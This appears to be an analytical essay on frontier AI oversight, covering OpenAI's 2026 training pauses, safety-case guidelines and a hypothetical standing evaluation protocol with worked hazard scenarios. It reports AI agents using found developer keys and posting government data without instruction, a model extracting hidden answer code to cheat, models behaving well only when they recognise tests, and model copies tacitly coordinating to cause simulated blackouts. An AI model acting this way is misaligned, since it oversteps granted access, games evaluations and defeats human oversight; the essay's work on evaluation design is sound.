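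OpenAI added a new test faster than it revised the framework. By 1 September it had taken the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about a repeat of the same incident, but much weaker evidence about other ways a model might exceed its instructions.

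### A second pause and new guidelines

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon reports that in one case they found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. Within hours the company paused training of its latest models again. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

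Anthropic believed its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents, which is reason to doubt that one developer had solved the problem.

Three days after the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for what the company should document before it continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

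A Chinese-language report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The team that wants to train a model explains how it will align, contain and monitor it. A colleague from outside that work looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

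These guidelines cover much of what OpenAI had to improvise in the summer. They give reasons for stopping that do not depend on a capability threshold, and they apply before and during training. OpenAI could therefore stop a run over a newly discovered hazard before it meets the five criteria for a tracked category. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors and the board's safety committee should have access to the documents, which lets them check the decision but not veto it.

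When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still introducing them internally and working on a framework to formalise them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after it said the existing one needed to change.

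## A standing AI evaluation protocol, tested on a hazard found during training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would let it stop a training run over a danger that nobody had listed, but the decision to restart would stay within the company. A standing evaluation protocol could settle in advance who tests for a new danger, under what conditions, and who decides what happens next. No one seems to have published such a protocol for severe AI hazards, so the one below is a hypothetical example for trying out the idea. It combines rules from the medical trials with evaluators' accounts of their own work, and its time limits and thresholds are illustrative.

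The closest published proposals come from medicine. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, suggest testing hospital prediction software in a platform trial, where each new version is added as an arm and old versions are dropped. The organisers agree beforehand which changes the engineers may make, and when they would pause the software or go back to an earlier version. In one example, a program that predicts sepsis becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off its alerts for those patients, engineers recalibrate it, and the new version runs silently for seven days before doctors see its alerts again. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, propose trials of medical AI systems that keep learning while in use. Both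 proposals deal with models that change, but the protocol here also has to handle a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

### What the core document settles

The structure follows REMAP-CAP, with one core document and a separate appendix for each hazard category.

| Subject | Rule in the core document |
|---|---|
| Model access | Outside evaluators can test checkpoints (copies of the model that the developer saves during training), a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and the model's written reasoning |
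| Test conditions | Every appendix uses the same tools, computing budget and minimum number of attempts, on a frozen copy of the model |
| Reporting | Evaluators send every result to a review panel within two days, including results that show nothing |
| Decisions | The developer's head of safety can impose a hold alone; only the panel, which is independent of the developer, can lift it |

Evaluators need access to checkpoints because some dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that wants this access for itself, but its point about timing is correct.

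*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see part of the model's internal activity and train it further. At the highest, they have full access to its internals. The protocol uses the middle level by default and the highest for hazards that a model might conceal. Testing a checkpoint counts as the lowest level in the paper's scheme, so a developer can allow it without revealing much about how the model works.

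The reporting rule lets the developer black out trade secrets but not change a conclusion. This would be stricter than some current practice. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement before the model's release, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

A government institute could host the panel. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that national AI safety institutes register the designs of sensitive studies and review their methods before anyone collects data. The panel in this design has more power than that, and without a law or a contract to grant that power, it could only advise.

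### Adding and retiring a hazard

Each appendix explains how one hazard could lead to severe harm and specifies the tests, the capability threshold, the required safeguards and how long a result stays valid. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three kinds of test that an appendix could use, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. Evaluators can compare the model's scores with those of an earlier model that posed an acceptable risk, test for a particular skill whose absence now prevents the harm, or simulate a large part of an attack.

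Anyone can file a warning about a new hazard, including the developer's engineers and outside evaluators. The panel then has two days to decide whether an existing appendix covers it. An appendix covers the hazard only if evaluators can adapt its tests to reproduce the behaviour behind the warning. If they can't, a provisional appendix takes effect at once and the panel reviews it within 30 days, a period borrowed from the FDA's draft. Unlike a new drug, the provisional appendix doesn't have to wait for its review, because it tightens the developer's rules.

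The panel also asks whether the new hazard makes other hazards worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends this in its review of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, whose framework had no way to add new risks to its risk modelling.

The order is reversed for dropping a hazard or raising a threshold, which the developer can do only after the panel approves. Tests become less informative as models improve, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a test stops being informative, its hazard stays on the list and counts as having no valid test.

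When a hazard has no valid test, the default is a hold. The developer may not release the model, and may not use or train it in the conditions that produced the warning. It may still run small, isolated experiments to study the problem. The panel must lift, change or extend the hold by day 30. If it misses that date, the hold continues. This default is stricter than the FDA's for a new arm, and it is the most burdensome rule in the design.

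### A known hazard in a new form

Suppose the cyberattack appendix tests whether a model can break into office networks, with a threshold of 20% success against a set of difficult targets. Partway through training, a checkpoint unexpectedly solves several exercises involving the computers that control factory machinery.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A routine test produces the warning; engineers freeze a copy of the checkpoint and tell the panel |
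| 1 | The head of safety bars the model from network tools; training continues on tasks that don't need them |
| 2 | The panel provisionally assigns the warning to the cyberattack appendix |
| 3–7 | Evaluators replace the office networks in the existing tests with simulated factory systems, then try the new tasks on human experts and the previous model |
| 8–12 | They look for the prompts and tools that bring out the checkpoint's best performance, then run 100 scored attempts; it succeeds in 15 |
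| 13–14 | They add 200 attempts, and the total comes to 45 successes in 300 |
| 15–16 | They repeat all 300 attempts on the latest checkpoint, with a similar result |
| 17 | The panel lifts the restriction and sets the date of the next test |
| 30 | The panel finishes its review of the amended appendix |

The first result, 15%, was below the threshold, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about 9% to 24%. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a claim of safety needs evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance, and that failing to find a significant difference is not enough. The protocol therefore requires the whole interval to be below the threshold. With 45 successes in 300 independent attempts, the upper end of the interval is just under 20%.

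Evaluators had to repeat the test because the model had trained for another two weeks. They could do so quickly, since most of the work had gone into building the tasks.

This timetable is realistic if the evaluators already have staff and access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, allowed one to two weeks for tests that involve some manual work and several weeks for the most intensive ones.

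The protocol works well in this case because the evaluators only had to make new targets. They already had access to the model, a scoring method, a threshold and a panel to report to. If the model had reached the threshold, the appendix would also have listed the safeguards.

The threshold is the weakest part. A 20% success rate may be tolerable for attacks on offices but not for attacks on factories, where one success could injure people. The panel would have to judge whether the old figure still made sense, much as statisticians in a basket trial judge whether results from one disease apply to another.

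### A hazard that no category covers

Suppose researchers put a different checkpoint into a simulated electricity market. Two hundred copies of the model bid on behalf of rival power companies, each with instructions to earn as much as it legally can. The copies exchange no messages, but they start to hold back supply at the same moments, which raises prices and causes simulated blackouts. Each copy can apparently predict what the others will do because they are all the same model.

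No copy has broken into a computer, deceived anyone or disobeyed an instruction, so the existing tests for cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control detect no problem.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher notices the blackouts, freezes the checkpoint and files a warning |
| 1 | In repeat runs, seven of ten markets made up of copies have blackouts, compared with none of ten markets made up of different models; the head of safety imposes the default hold |
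| 2 | The panel finds that no appendix fits; the nearest, loss of control, tests one copy at a time |
| 3–5 | A provisional appendix takes effect, with a description of the behaviour and a possible route to harm, but no test or threshold |
| 6–15 | Evaluators vary the number of copies and what each can see; the blackouts appear once copies make up about half of the bidders |
| 16–28 | Two teams design tests and word the bidders' instructions differently; one finds coordination in 60% of markets and the other in 15% |
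| 30 | The panel has to decide without a valid test |

The behaviour was clear by day 1. If it made no difference whether the bidders were copies, there would be about a 0.15% chance of all seven blackouts falling in the markets made up of copies. But nobody knows how much coordination would be dangerous outside a simulation, or which of the two tests better predicts it.

On day 30 the panel could extend the hold, let training resume without tasks in which copies interact, or allow release with a limit on how many copies may bid in one market. The protocol has no rule for choosing among these options, but it provides a hold, a frozen checkpoint to study, and a named panel that must decide by a set date.

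That is still useful. The greatest danger comes on day 2, when the warning could easily be misfiled under loss of control. The tests in that appendix would then find no problem, and the developer could restart training. The requirement to reproduce the original behaviour prevents this, because those tests run a single copy and can't show copies coordinating.

REMAP-CAP's pandemic plan had the same limit, since it would have been of little use against Zika.

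### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

The sponsor of a platform trial chooses which drug to add next and has earlier data on it. A developer who discovers a new hazard has no such data, and can't postpone the hazard until they are ready, because it is already in the model. The COVID-19 trials are a closer match because their organisers didn't choose the disease, but they still chose which drugs to test and knew from the start that they wanted to prevent deaths. The factory hazard is like a new drug in one respect, because earlier cyberattack tests provide background data, but there are no comparable data for the electricity market hazard.

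The treatments in a medical platform trial also share an endpoint and a randomised control arm. Survival could be the final endpoint for every drug in STAMPEDE's original comparisons, but a success rate for break-ins and a rate of market coordination measure different things, so evaluators can't use one control arm for both. Adding hazards to a protocol therefore saves administrative work but doesn't provide the statistical gain of a shared control arm.

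The gain could come from treating models as the arms instead, as Fosset and colleagues do. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to measure how much a model improves people's ability to do harm by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. They also test the model alone. As an example of the smallest effect such a study should be able to detect, they give a fivefold increase, such as 30% of people completing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and 6% without it. If evaluators tested four models at once, the models could share the group without AI, and by the square-root rule that group should be twice as large as each of the others. As in HEALEY, a control group would become less reliable over time, because ordinary tools improve too.

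When a test has no human participants, evaluators can run the same frozen checkpoint many times and change a single condition, such as whether the other bidders are copies. This is an advantage over medicine, where doctors can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

However, the frozen checkpoint may soon be out of date. A drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a four-week evaluation that the evaluators' version no longer represents the one the developer releases. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes using patients from an earlier trial to help evaluate a new model, but only if their treatment and outcomes would have been comparable under the new trial. Reusing an old checkpoint's results on a hazard would similarly require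 the new checkpoint to behave like the old one, which evaluators can't know without some testing.

Ordinary benchmark scores might show when studies with human participants need repeating. Vaccaro and colleagues note that these studies can take months, while models advance from week to week. They suggest using older studies to forecast how a rise in benchmark scores affects people's ability to do harm. Evaluators would then run a new study as a spot check or when the forecast passes a set limit. This could work for a gradual improvement in a known skill, but it would probably miss the market coordination, which no ordinary benchmark measures.

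The last difference is that a model may recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low deception rates it found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The error can also be in the opposite direction. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

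Evaluators can try to blind the model by making a test look like ordinary work. A standing protocol makes this harder because it reuses tests, and descriptions of them may end up in later models' training data. Evaluators would need to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

### The cost of a missed hazard

Drug regulators worry a great deal about approving a useless drug, but in hazard testing the worse mistake is to miss a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend at least 95% power, higher than the 90% that STAMPEDE's organisers planned for their final survival test. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, since strict ones can cause evaluators to miss real risks.

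Even at 95% power, the chance of missing at least one hazard grows with the number present. If a model has ten hazards and each test independently misses 5% of the time, the chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one miss. Ten hazards in one model is a pessimistic assumption, but even with two the chance of a miss is about 10%.

The table shows what happens if evaluators change the rule for each test. It uses the standard formula for one-sided tests.

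| Rule for each of the ten tests | False alarm if the hazard is absent | Miss if it is present | Chance of at least one miss in ten | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% power | 5% | 5% | 40% | 100 |
| Same size, corrected for ten comparisons | 0.5% | 24% | 93% | 100 |
| Same size, with a more lenient cutoff | 24% | 0.5% | 5% | 100 |
| Larger test | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 164 |

A correction designed to prevent false positives would make misses much more common here. The lenient cutoff solves the problem of misses, but a model with none of the ten hazards would set off at least one false alarm 93% of the time. If each alarm led to a hold, developers would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Larger tests are a better solution where possible. Running 64% more attempts adds little expense to an automated test but a lot to a study that needs human volunteers.

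The misses may not be independent either, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. In the extreme case, the ten tests always succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one miss then drops to 5%, but when one test misses its hazard, they all do. The expected number of misses stays at 0.5 per model. A shared control arm has a similar effect on false positives in a drug trial. Clustering seems worse for severe hazards, since several safeguards could be missing at once, so the appendices should not all rely on the same kind of test.

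These figures also assume that a test for the hazard exists. On day 0, none of the standard tests covered the electricity market hazard, so they were certain to miss it.

### Can testing and review keep up?

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). The average gap between releases was 16 days.

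| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's automated tests, with checking and reporting | 1–2 weeks |
| Its most intensive tests | Several weeks |
| Outside evaluators' access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | About one week |
| Minimum in the EU Code of Practice for most evaluations | 20 business days |
| Review of a new appendix in this design | 30 days |
| Average gap between the Gemini 4 releases | 16 days |

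If the panel had begun a 30-day review on the day Carbon came out, the review would have been due on 10 December, after Hydrogen and Neon had both been released. If new checks could only start after the review, neither model would have been checked for the new hazard before release. This is the main reason for making a provisional appendix take effect at once.

Otherwise, the comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the panel reviews each appendix once rather than once per model. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a hazard first becomes detectable, since a developer has checkpoints well before release.

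Testing is harder to fit in because it has to be done for each model. Twenty business days is four weeks, so evaluators would have had to start on Carbon by 13 October, Hydrogen by 15 October and Neon by 21 October. They would have been testing all three at once for almost three weeks. The Frontier Model Forum says in a report on outside assessment that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

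Evaluators could save time by comparing a new model with a similar one already judged acceptable. Frontier Model Forum members may treat the new model as an acceptable risk if it is broadly less capable than the earlier one, or about equally capable and protected by the same safeguards. Neon scored one point above Carbon on a general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so it might qualify as about equal. But a general score is only weak evidence about a particular hazard, and it provides no evidence about a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure.

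Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. The factory case took 16 days even though the tests already existed, so an evaluator with one week of access could not have finished it.

A fast release schedule also makes the default hold more disruptive. At Google's pace, a 30-day hold spans almost two releases, which gives a developer's staff a reason not to file a warning. The design limits this problem, though it can't remove the incentive, by letting outside evaluators file warnings and by restricting only the conditions in which the behaviour appeared.

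### Would a standing protocol give false assurance?

The best argument for a standing protocol is that it would set the rules before anyone knew which model they would delay. A developer negotiating access, thresholds and publication during an emergency has strong reasons to prefer lenient terms. Common test conditions would also make results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes comparison difficult now.

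Outside evaluators' access still depends largely on what each developer offers. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. A protocol agreed in advance would at least give outsiders a fixed standard for judging such shortfalls.

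Critics could reply that a formal protocol would make weak science look strong. AI Security Institute staff wrote in their early account that the field was too young to certify a system as safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still reports widespread questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. People who see a model pass every appendix may conclude that it is safe, although the appendices cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common flaws in safety arguments includes a similar mistake, treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

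A standing list could also reduce the chance of finding something new. Evaluators who have one week to complete ten appendices will spend the week on the appendices. The researcher who noticed the blackouts was not running any of the standard tests.

Each report could give the estimated miss rate beside every result, name the checkpoint and the result's expiry date, and list the hazards that have no valid test. The core document could reserve a fifth of the evaluators' time for open-ended exploration, with no appendix to complete. These changes would make the gaps visible to a careful reader, though a company could still announce that its model had passed.

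The objection is strongest if the panel cannot enforce a hold. In the factory case, a developer might accept the panel's advice because the result was favourable and the delay was short. In the electricity market case, the developer would face an open-ended delay over a behaviour that had harmed nobody outside a simulation, while its competitors kept releasing models. If the developer could overrule the panel on day 30, the process would look independent to the public even though the developer had made the decision.
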